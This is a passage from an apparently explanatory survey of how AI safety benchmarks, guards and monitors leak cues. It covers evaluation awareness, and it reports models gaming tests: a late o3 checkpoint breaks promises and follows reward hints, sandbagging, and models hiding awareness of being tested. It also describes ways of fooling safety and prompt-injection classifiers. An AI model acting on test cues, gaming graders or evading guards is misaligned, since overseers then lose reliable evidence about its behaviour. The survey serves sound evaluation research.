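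The benchmark's creators responded with a version that has only one wrong answer per question, which they tried to match to the correct one in format and length. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025) argues that models probably hadn't been using the tricks, because nearly all of them did better with two options than with many. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because random guessing also scores higher with two options, so a model could have used the tricks on some of the original questions and still improved. The creators also found that models performed very similarly on the two versions, and they recommend the new one in case future models learn the tricks.

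The new version of TruthfulQA also leaks. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to choose between the two answers without seeing the question, and it was right 83% of the time. They add that a model that can see the question won't necessarily use such a shortcut. Some of the correct choices may also reflect knowledge rather than surface cues. Many TruthfulQA answers are full sentences that restate the question, so a model that knows the subject can recognise the false one from the answer alone.

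Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, largely avoided this problem by using a classifier with no knowledge of the world. It sees only six features of an answer:

- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges
- its length in words
- the average length of its words
- how varied its vocabulary is

With these features alone, the classifier labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, against 50% for guessing. The count of negations matters most, and accuracy falls to 62.5% without it. The project page for *Judging by the Cover* reports that 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones.

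A model trained on data where surface cues predict the label can learn those cues instead of the property being tested. Namjoo and colleagues trained nine classifiers on TruthfulQA, using the internal representations of existing language models. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new questions with the cues reversed, so that the false answers were longer, hedged and opened with a negation, while the true ones were bare assertions. Five classifiers scored below 50%, and the lowest scored 26.7%. On ordinary factual questions, all nine scored between 53% and 68%.

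Two benchmarks for detecting hallucinations, or statements that a model has made up, leak more than TruthfulQA. Namjoo and colleagues measured this by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random item of one class above a random item of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the six features, the classifier scored 0.715 on TruthfulQA, 0.821 on the medical benchmark MedHallu, and 0.973 on HaluEval QA. In HaluEval QA, the made-up answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so length is almost enough to identify the label. Another benchmark, HaluBench, shares this fault because it took 10,000 of its 14,900 test items from HaluEval QA.

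### Trigger words in safety classifiers

Developers often put a classifier in front of a language model to reject harmful prompts. They train it on labelled examples, which can contain the same kinds of cue as a benchmark. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for such cues in the training data of WildGuard, a widely studied classifier. They scored each word w by how strongly it goes with a label y:

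p(w, y) × log( p(y | w) / p(y) ).

A word scores high when it is common and makes the label much more likely. The five strongest signs of a safe prompt were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". The safe examples tend to be questions and the harmful ones commands, such as "Write a blog post".

Tasawong and colleagues then strung together random words associated with harmful prompts. WildGuard and another classifier, NemoGuard, rejected more of these strings as they grew longer. The researchers also added up to 100 safe-looking words to 683 harmful prompts. NemoGuard then wrongly accepted as many as 135 of the prompts, but WildGuard accepted only 20, or 3%.

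WildGuard seems to do more than count words. It caught 91.5% of the harmful prompts in the XSTest benchmark, even though those prompts contain many more safe-looking words than harmful-looking ones.

Other guards screen for prompt injection, in which an attacker writes instructions meant to override the developer's. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these guards on harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, such as "override". The table shows how often four of the guards rejected harmless prompts.

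| Guard | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts without the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference between the first two columns to the trigger words, but those columns come from different sets of prompts. The last column gives a fairer comparison. Removing the words eliminates 30 of the 40 extra points for ProtectAIv2, but only 11 of 49 for LakeraGuard, so something else about those prompts must also cause LakeraGuard to flag them.

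A prompt's layout can act as a cue. In attack data, the malicious instruction often comes last. Li and colleagues gave a Llama 3 model trained to resist prompt injection prompts that each contained two harmless exam questions. The model refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second.

A benchmark won't reveal these faults if its attacks contain the usual words in the usual place and its safe prompts don't. *The Illusion of Intent* reports an extreme case involving probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. When the researchers removed telltale words, the probes' AUC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe that had only lost its information would score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means the probes now usually ranked harmful prompts as safer than harmless ones, so removing the words may have introduced a misleading cue.

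### When the cue is evidence

Some of these cues are legitimate evidence. The tag in AgentDojo-Traj is one, if the deployed system marks untrusted text the same way. A tool that deletes files also deserves more suspicion than one that reads them. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that a question about a misconception often calls for the answer "No".

Tasawong and colleagues' attempt to reduce WildGuard's reliance on keywords shows the drawback of treating every cue as a fault. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps the keywords, and subtracted part of the shuffled prompt's score from the original prompt's score. When they did this for the words associated with harm, WildGuard rejected fewer harmless prompts, raising precision across six benchmarks from 69.2% to 75.0%, but it also missed more harmful ones, and recall fell from 93.6% to 86.3%.

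But legitimate evidence can still make a benchmark too easy. The hard part of a guard's job in AgentDojo-Traj is telling whether an agent that has read untrusted text is now obeying it. All 673 tagged steps involve such text, and 321 of them are safe. A tester could score the guard on those steps alone. The guard could still use the tag, but since every step would have it, a rule based only on the tag would have a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

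### Capability as a rival explanation

General capability, though not a surface cue, can also raise a model's score on a safety benchmark without improving the quality the benchmark is meant to measure. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title of their paper, *Safetywashing*, to name the practice of presenting such gains as progress in safety.

To measure the problem, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum on which the models differed most. They used this sum, which captured 71% of the variation, as each model's capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. This correlation is 1 if the models are in the same order on both and 0 if the orders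 are unrelated.

The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, two common tests of whether models give the answers people prefer. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 0.40 as low, but they warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A test that scored models by coin flips would have a correlation near zero.

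TruthfulQA's creators reply to this criticism that truthfulness requires both knowledge and an inclination to tell the truth. If every company trained its models to be truthful, most of the remaining differences would come from knowledge, yet the benchmark could still have helped the companies do that training. This is a good defence of TruthfulQA as a development target, but it also implies that when one such model outscores another, the most likely reason is that it knows more.

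How strongly benchmark results correlate with capability can depend on the metric. Wang and colleagues compared 20 models' R-Judge results with their scores on MMLU and GPQA, two exam-style tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| R-Judge metric | Rank correlation with MMLU | Rank correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Share of safe records cleared | 0.16 | 0.07 |

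All three rows use the same verdicts from the same models. Spotting danger, which more capable models seem to do better, raises a model's score on the first two metrics but not on the last. Small samples can mislead. In the first nine models Wang and colleagues tested, the correlation between MMLU and the share of safe records cleared was 0.85, not 0.16.

Mistaking capability for safety would matter less if capable models were also safer. Wang and colleagues found that capability correlated at 0.60 with success on ordinary retail tasks but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The negative correlation shrank to −0.16 when they expanded the sample from 21 models to 40, so it doesn't establish that capable models behave worse. Developers still have reason not to infer good conduct from a score that mostly follows capability.

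After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, one benchmark did predict safety on another test. Scores on AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks, had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Some correlation is expected because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97, because the sample included only 19 models.

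In AgentHarm, a model can also look safe because it lacks capability, since failed attempts at harmful tasks count in its favour. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared across benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score, 0.89. But it produced valid output for only 116 of 300 items in InjecAgent, another test of agents that use tools, so some of its high AgentHarm score may reflect an inability to use the tools.

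## What if the cue reveals that the model is being tested?

The cues discussed so far reveal which answer or action scores well. A cue that reveals only that a test is under way can also spoil the test if the model already knows what evaluators usually want. The visible supervisor in the absent supervisor gridworld is a simple early example of such a cue.

Suppose a test puts a model in charge of a fictional company's email and gives it a chance to blackmail an executive. Nothing in the emails indicates that blackmail loses points, but the scenario may be so contrived that the model recognises it as a safety test. The model may have read about such tests during training, so unlike the robot with the lamp, it needs no labels. There is also no obvious detail to remove, because the cue may be the neatness of the whole story.

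Researchers use the term *evaluation awareness* for three things they measure: whether a model can tell that it is being tested, whether it behaves differently as a result, and whether it mentions the test in its visible reasoning. Only a change of behaviour distorts a score, and it is the hardest of the three to measure because testers rarely know what the model would have done if it had not noticed the test.

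The measures can move in opposite directions. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite AISI's figures for two successive versions of Claude Opus:

| Model | Identified a test when asked afterwards | Mentioned a test without being asked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.5% | 2.3% |

A developer who counted only spontaneous mentions would have concluded that awareness had fallen. Asking the model afterwards has a weakness too, because the question may draw its attention to something it hadn't noticed while working.

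### How well can models detect a test?

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measure detection by showing a model a transcript and asking where it came from. They use 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. The model answers up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the exchange was meant to produce something useful or to assess the model. P(eval) is the fraction of answers that indicate an evaluation rather than deployment.

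The main result is an AUC, which depends only on how P(eval) ranks the transcripts. Li and colleagues prefer this to a simple count because the questions may make a model suspicious. If the questions raise P(eval) equally for all transcripts, the ranking and the AUC stay the same. Li and colleagues also choose the questions separately for each model, since a fixed set can lower the AUC by as much as 0.08.

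All twelve models tested did much better than chance. Their AUCs ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, and developers have since released stronger ones, so detection has probably improved further.

Some of this success may come from crude differences between the two groups. About 76% of the evaluation transcripts are chats, compared with 56% of the deployment ones, so a rule that labels every chat an evaluation would have an AUC of 0.60. Many of the evaluation chats are short quiz questions, while the deployment set has more coding sessions.

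Whether a model identifies a transcript as an evaluation also depends on what it is asked. GPT-5.4 almost always identified transcripts from two work-related benchmarks as evaluations when asked about their origin, but almost never when asked about the motivation behind them. Both answers are reasonable, because a benchmark can consist of problems that somebody really needed to solve.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open-weight models, though not every experiment used every model. On a set of 500 chat transcripts, 24 models detected evaluations better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUC of 0.714, below the 0.819 people achieved in earlier research. Training a model to follow instructions raised its AUC by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of only about 0.07.

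They then used prompts that separate format from purpose, so that some real requests look like benchmark questions and some evaluations look like casual chat. The best AUC fell to 0.622. Gemma-2-9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama-3.1-8B from 0.644 to 0.491, because both classified nearly everything in a benchmark format as an evaluation. A model can therefore appear to detect tests when it is only recognising their format. A model that has learned only to recognise exam questions would probably miss a safety test disguised as office email.

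### Does detection change behaviour?

Nayan and colleagues studied behaviour by giving one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 2,587 prompt pairs. Each pair described the same task, once as real and once as hypothetical.

| Response | Real | Hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| Firm refusal | 16.5% | 10.7% |
| Soft refusal | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Compliance | 11.2% | 11.4% |
| Ambiguous | 72.1% | 77.6% |

Firm refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points, but ambiguous answers replaced them and compliance hardly changed. A hypothetical task also isn't quite the same as a test, since people discuss hypothetical actions that they would refuse to take, without suspecting that anyone is grading them.

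A broader experiment put harmful requests to 35 models and varied the framing. Average compliance was 18.0% for the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real. If the models were behaving well only for the grader, the "real" framing should have raised compliance. Perhaps any reminder that the answer matters makes them more careful.

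The effects varied widely around the averages. A hypothetical framing raised compliance by 30 points in Qwen2-7B but barely changed the average. The effect was statistically significant in 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing.

Nayan and colleagues also checked whether six measures of awareness and its effects are correlated across models. Only one of the 15 correlations was significant: models that were better at detecting evaluations were less affected by the framing of harmful requests (−0.79). Detection on ordinary transcripts was not significantly correlated with format-controlled detection (−0.18) or with how clearly the model's internal activity distinguished tests from real use (−0.11). Each comparison covers only 32 to 36 models, so it could easily have missed a modest correlation. Still, a good detection score doesn't imply that a model will act on what it detects.

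When a model does act on such a cue, the test result can be wrong in either direction. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it believes nothing in a simulation has consequences. In a capability test, it may use its knowledge of the benchmark to cheat, or it may *sandbag* (deliberately underperform). If the capability is dangerous, sandbagging makes the model look safer than it is.

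In one experiment, Nayan and colleagues altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B along a direction that separates tests from real use. Pushing it towards "deployment" made the model comply with fewer harmful requests, and pushing it towards "evaluation" made it comply with more, with shifts of about 7.5 points. Random pushes had no such effect. A test that this model recognised could therefore make it look worse than it would be in use, which is the less familiar kind of error.

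A cue that reveals the test doesn't entitle developers to dismiss bad behaviour as play-acting. Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which reports the models' safety tests. The company attributed the change to uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Awareness that a model doesn't mention

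In their system cards, developers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by searching its written reasoning for mentions of a test. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions evaluations significantly more often than the company's earlier models did. High rates can seriously hinder assessment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of an Anthropic model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

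OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a wider category, *metagaming*, for reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. If the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result, OpenAI calls it *oversight gaming*. Both measures depend on what the model writes down, so low rates aren't necessarily good news. The same card reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI concludes that Astra is better aligned than Sol, but lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its evidence. In a separate post on metagaming, OpenAI warns that such reasoning may not stay legible as training continues.

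Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can search it for signs of test awareness. Heidari and colleagues did this with probes in six open-weight models. In every model, the probe at the best layer distinguished evaluation prompts from real conversations with an AUC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness, and the correlation between the probe's score and the written signs was below 0.19.

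The probe's rank correlation for Qwen3-32B peaked at 0.188. Because only about 5% of the model's outputs showed any awareness of being tested, even a perfect predictor could reach only about 0.39, roughly twice the probe's peak. But a random direction in the model's activity reached 0.134, so the probe added little, and in four of the six models it did no better than a random direction.

In a more demanding check, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its final answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and to stop discussing evaluations in its reasoning. The symbol served as a label for unspoken awareness. They tried ten probes and two other families of methods for reading internal activity, all without access to the symbol's meaning, but none reliably predicted the symbol.

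The result is discouraging, but the symbol may indicate something narrower than evaluation awareness. When the system prompt identified the model as one that uses the symbol, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU's exam questions, but in only 5% of answers to HarmBench's harmful requests and 0.2% of answers in a test of agents' misconduct. It also appeared in 14.8% of answers to real users. The trained model seems to recognise exams much better than safety tests, so a probe for evaluations in general could be right even when it disagrees with the symbol.

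### Do models care what the grader wants?

Detecting a test matters most in a model that adjusts its behaviour to the score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define *reward-seeking* as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They measured it in four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run with no safety training.

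The obvious experiment would be to put the grader's preference in the prompt. But a model might not believe it, or might recognise it as a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants. The researchers instead trained the models further on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers. For each comparison they made two copies of a model. In one copy's documents, the grader G prefers a feature f and another authority D, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers its opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the preferences. The measure is

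grader gap = rate of f when G wants f and D doesn't − rate of f when D wants f and G doesn't.

The opposing authority is necessary because a model that learns only that the grader likes double quotes in code might assume that users like them too.

The first experiments used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotes. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports results on 14 coding evaluations. On average, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their choices between the other authorities changed much less, so it is unlikely that they had simply absorbed the documents better. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

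Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of coding style. In this task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, although it needs the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Grader gap |
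|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing the task. It seems to have already treated finishing as the goal, and it became honest when it learned that honesty was rewarded. A cue that reveals an honesty test could have the same effect without extra training, and the model would then pass the test.

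The method also worked fairly well on models whose preferences the researchers knew. Rewarding another open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, for cheating on coding tests raised its average grader gap from 33 to 86 points. A version trained to please users was harder to identify, and it still slightly favoured the grader on three of four evaluations. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the o3 versions studied lacked the safety training that the released model had.

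A simpler design gives similar results. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the model has to output a number, and its instructions conflict with a hint that odd numbers earn reward. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early version or the released model. It did so when the hint mentioned a "reward", "score" or "grade", but not when it mentioned a "cost" or "loss", so the model wasn't just copying the hint. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt explained that this would be misaligned or warned that a person would review its reasoning. In some of the cases with the warning, it reasoned its way to the conclusion that the warning was a bluff.

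The discussion under the post shows how hard such behaviour is to interpret. One commenter argues that only a model seeking immediate reward would cheat so openly, because a model with a hidden long-term aim would avoid revealing itself. Another replies that the model may have expected no serious penalty for being caught, and that its reasoning is tangled enough to support almost any interpretation. They also disagree about whether the released o3 cheats less because safety training removed much of the tendency or because it taught the model to recognise traps.

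### Would more realistic tests solve the problem?

If unrealistic scenarios give tests away, the natural remedy is to make tests look like ordinary use. As a step towards this, OpenAI's card for Astra includes a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is more reassuring than a good result in an invented blackmail story, because tasks drawn from real work should contain fewer signs of a test.

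Real material can still contain signs of a test. One proposed method takes a real conversation, removes the last reply and has the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that in conversations rebuilt this way, the style of the original model still affected how real they seemed. Models judged conversations with Claude more likely to be real than conversations with GPT or Gemini models, even when the researchers replaced the last nine messages.

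*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* raises a more basic objection. It describes an initial assumption that o3 was trying to work out whether a scenario was real. But the model often correctly identified an alignment test and chose the misaligned action anyway, and its reasoning seemed to focus more on what the grader would reward. Making scenarios more realistic would do little to change this, since a model can expect even a perfectly realistic coding task to be graded. The toy environment was designed so that whether the scenario was real would not be in question, and the late version of the model still followed the hint.

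Another risk is that developers who keep revising a test until models stop mentioning that it is one will end up with a test that models recognise silently. A participant in the discussion worries that AI companies are not careful enough about this. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show why a fall in mentions isn't enough to conclude that a test has become more realistic.

Realism is still useful despite these objections, because a realistic test resembles the situations in which people will use the model, so its result should carry over better even if the model suspects a test. But such a test can't show how the model would behave if it believed that nobody was grading it. Højmark and colleagues suggest studying this by changing the model's beliefs, although they doubt that the method will keep working on models capable enough to notice a planted belief.

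## Which methods from dataset-artifact research detect a leak?

The best-developed methods for finding a cue, whether it is a score, an early ending or a sign of a test, come from research on *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The model reads a premise and a hypothesis, then decides whether the hypothesis must be true if the premise is (entailment), might be true (neutral) or can't be true (contradiction). Since the label describes a relation between the two sentences, the hypothesis alone shouldn't reveal much about the label.

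Two teams trained classifiers that took only the hypothesis as input. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) used a simple classifier based on words and word pairs, and *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) used a neural network. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on the two largest datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI.

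| Test items | Always the commonest label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, familiar genres | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

The cause was how people had written the sentences. SNLI's paid workers saw a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. For entailment, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "animal" for "dog". For neutral, they added a reason or purpose, which made the sentences longer. For contradiction, they used words like "nobody", or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The instructions may have encouraged these habits, since their example paired a caption about two dogs running through a field with an entailed sentence about "animals outdoors" and a neutral one about puppies running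 "to catch a stick".

People asked to write safe and unsafe scenarios for a testbed probably develop similar habits. Poliak and colleagues tested a classifier that saw only the hypotheses in ten datasets. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, with the largest relative gains where workers had written hypotheses for a given label. It gained nothing on three of the five datasets where people had only judged existing pairs. Poliak and colleagues don't consider this a general trend, though, and one automatically generated dataset also leaked badly.

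### Partial-input baselines

A hypothesis-only classifier is a *partial-input baseline*, a model given only part of the input, which shouldn't be enough to solve the task. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the method: choose the part, cut every training and test example down to it, train a new model from scratch, and test it. Retraining matters because a model trained on whole inputs may fail on a shortened input just because it looks unlike its training data.

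For a testbed, the equivalent is:

1. Record episodes from several different policies, with the R* of each.
2. Delete everything except the suspected channel, such as the pixels of a counter or the number of steps.
3. Train a new model to predict R* from what is left.
4. Test it on other episodes, and compare it with a model that sees nothing.

The auditor can also train an agent on the channel alone, as Song and colleagues did with Sonic's scoreboard.

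A good score proves that the channel carries information about R*, but as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes, the existence of a cue doesn't show that models use it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found such a cue in a public sample from LinuxArena, which tests agents in live software environments. Attacks had shorter shell commands than honest work, and average command length alone separated the two with an AUC of 0.910. A monitor built on Claude Opus 4.6 could also tell them apart, but not just by length. Among records with similar command lengths, its AUC was still 0.896, while the AUC for length fell to 0.607.

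Gururangan and colleagues went further and concluded that full models rely heavily on artifacts. They split the SNLI test into items their hypothesis-only classifier got right and items it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second, where a model that simply followed the classifier's rule would have scored zero. The gap between the two groups is consistent with their conclusion, but the second group may also be harder for other reasons.

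### Training on the test set

Many benchmarks consist only of a test set, which leaves no data for training a baseline. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) solve this with cross-validation in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They study benchmarks that ask questions about images or videos, and they give their baseline, the language model Qwen2-7B, only the text. They split the test questions into five parts, train the model on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until they have scored every part. Then they subtract the score the same model gets without training.

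| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(The gains come from unrounded scores. A score is the average probability the model gives to the correct option or, for questions with a numerical answer, a measure of how close it came.)

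The two benchmarks with large gains use questions generated from templates. The answer to over half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench is 2. Among the CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer, 64 mention books, and books are the right answer to 60 of those.

Subtracting a model's blind score before training on the test's text from its blind score afterward separates patterns in the test from what the model already knew. GPT-4o answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the image, so a simple blind test would make MMMU look badly flawed. But training on MMMU's text hardly helps Qwen, which suggests that GPT-4o mostly draws on general knowledge. A simple blind test can also miss patterns that a model could learn. Without training, Qwen scores about the same on MMStar as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, but training adds 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench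 questions and only 5.4 on MMStar.

Even an honest developer who avoids training on test answers may well train on data from the same generator. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions built from VSI-Bench's templates and different scenes. The model's score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points when it was tested with the video and by 18.8 when it was tested without it. An agent trained in environments that share a testbed's code could learn the testbed's leaks in the same way.

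The audit can itself leak if its features depend on the answers. In one version, Brown and colleagues gave a simpler classifier hand-made features, such as the average size of each kind of object, and excluded candidate features that depended on the answer to the question being scored. They suggest checking for this by shuffling the answers in the held-out data and confirming that none of its features change.

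### Usable information

Accuracy has the same weakness as F1: if 90% of episodes are safe, a model that always answers "safe" is right 90% of the time. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, instead measure how far the input improves a model's predictions, in bits:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Here Y is the label, X is the cue, and V is a family of models, such as every version of one network that training could produce. A model's loss on a label is −log₂ of the probability it gave that label. H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss any model in V can achieve without an input, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with X as input. To estimate the difference, an auditor trains one model on the cue and another on empty inputs, then compares their average loss on new examples.

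Suppose half of a testbed's episodes are safe, so H_V(Y) is 1 bit. A cue predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, equally often for safe and unsafe episodes, and the model accordingly gives its answer a probability of 0.9. Then

H_V(Y | X) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469,

I_V(X → Y) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

The cue removes just over half of the uncertainty. In the testbed where 90% of episodes are safe, the uncertainty starts at 0.469 bits. A model that always answers "safe" is 90% accurate there but removes zero bits of uncertainty.

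The estimate is reliable only if the model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy. If the model gave each of its answers a probability of 0.999 but was right 90% of the time, the estimate would fall to 0.002 bits, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the channel has no leak. Ethayarajh and colleagues saw a milder case on SNLI, where the estimated information dropped well before accuracy did as their models overfitted.

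The choice of V also matters. Encrypting a text preserves its information but makes it unusable to most models. Similarly, a weak model may extract nothing from a log file that a stronger agent could use, so the auditor's model should be at least as capable as the agents the testbed is for.

SNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Together, the two sentences give the language model BERT about 1.19 bits of information about the label, averaged over the three labels. The hypothesis alone gives 0.57 bits, and the premise alone gives almost none. Shuffling the words of both sentences still leaves 1.11 bits, so a model hardly needs word order to do well on this test.

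The method can also measure how much information a cue adds to what is already available. This helps describe a leak, but a low value doesn't rule one out. In the vase and lamp example, the lamp adds zero bits once the robot can see whether the vase is broken, but the robot can still learn to follow the lamp.

### Adversarial filtering

The methods so far require the auditor to suspect a channel. *Adversarial filtering* searches for predictable items without a guess about why they are predictable. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a fast version called AFLite, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it more widely. It works as follows:

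1. Train a network on a small sample, set that sample aside, and use the network to turn every other item into a list of numbers.
2. Split the items at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on one part and predict the labels of the other.
3. Score each item by how often the classifiers that hadn't trained on it predicted its label correctly.
4. Remove the items with the highest scores and start again from step 2. Stop when too few items pass a set threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

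On SNLI, filtering with AFLite lowered the accuracy of the language model RoBERTa from 92.6% to 62.6%, and that of a hypothesis-only version from 72.0% to 48.5%. Training on a random subset of the same size lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by only about 4 points. Some of the drop is inevitable because AFLite removes items that are easy for such models. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may discard genuinely easy examples.

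That is a serious drawback for safety tests, because an episode in which an agent deletes a company's backups may be predictable simply because it is plainly dangerous, and a good test should include some such episodes. It seems better to filter on the suspected channel alone, as Brown and colleagues do with the text of visual questions. At one setting, their automatic filter removed 54% of VSI-Bench. The advantage of a model that saw the video over the same model without it grew to between 14.1 and 14.7 points, compared with about 12.4 after random removal. Filters they wrote by hand for each question type raised the advantage to 16.7 points, but removed 86% of one type and 2% of another, so the result is in some ways a different test.

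Filtering can also create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if every contradiction containing "no" is deleted, the word will indicate that a sentence is not a contradiction. Filtering can't help with a score display that appears in every episode, because there are no clean episodes to keep.

### Contrast sets

Another approach keeps the cue and changes the right answer. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits to existing test items, usually changing the correct label. For example, "two similarly-colored and similarly-posed chow dogs" might become three dogs, or two cats, while the picture stays the same. The experts did not look at a model's answers, so that the edits wouldn't target one model's weaknesses. A model is *consistent* on a set if it gets the original and every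 edited version right.

Comparing the two versions catches shortcuts because a rule that looks only at the cue must give both the same answer. If the labels differ, the rule gets exactly one right, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is zero.

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, and models scored 5 to 26 points lower on them than on the original test sets. On DROP, which tests reading and arithmetic, the score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and the model was consistent on only 39% of the sets. The researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets and lost between 0.4 and 6.8 points, so greater difficulty explains little of the models' decline. Most edits took one to three minutes to make.

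In a testbed, the auditor could leave the lamp as it is and move the vase off the short route, which makes that route the right one. For a guard, the auditor could keep the tool and the tag around outside text but change the user's request so that the same action becomes legitimate. A model that fails on such a pair lacks the intended rule for cases close to the original, but a model that passes may still lack the rule, because no set of pairs covers every relevant change. Gardner and colleagues call this "solely negative predictive power".

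### Holding out whole groups

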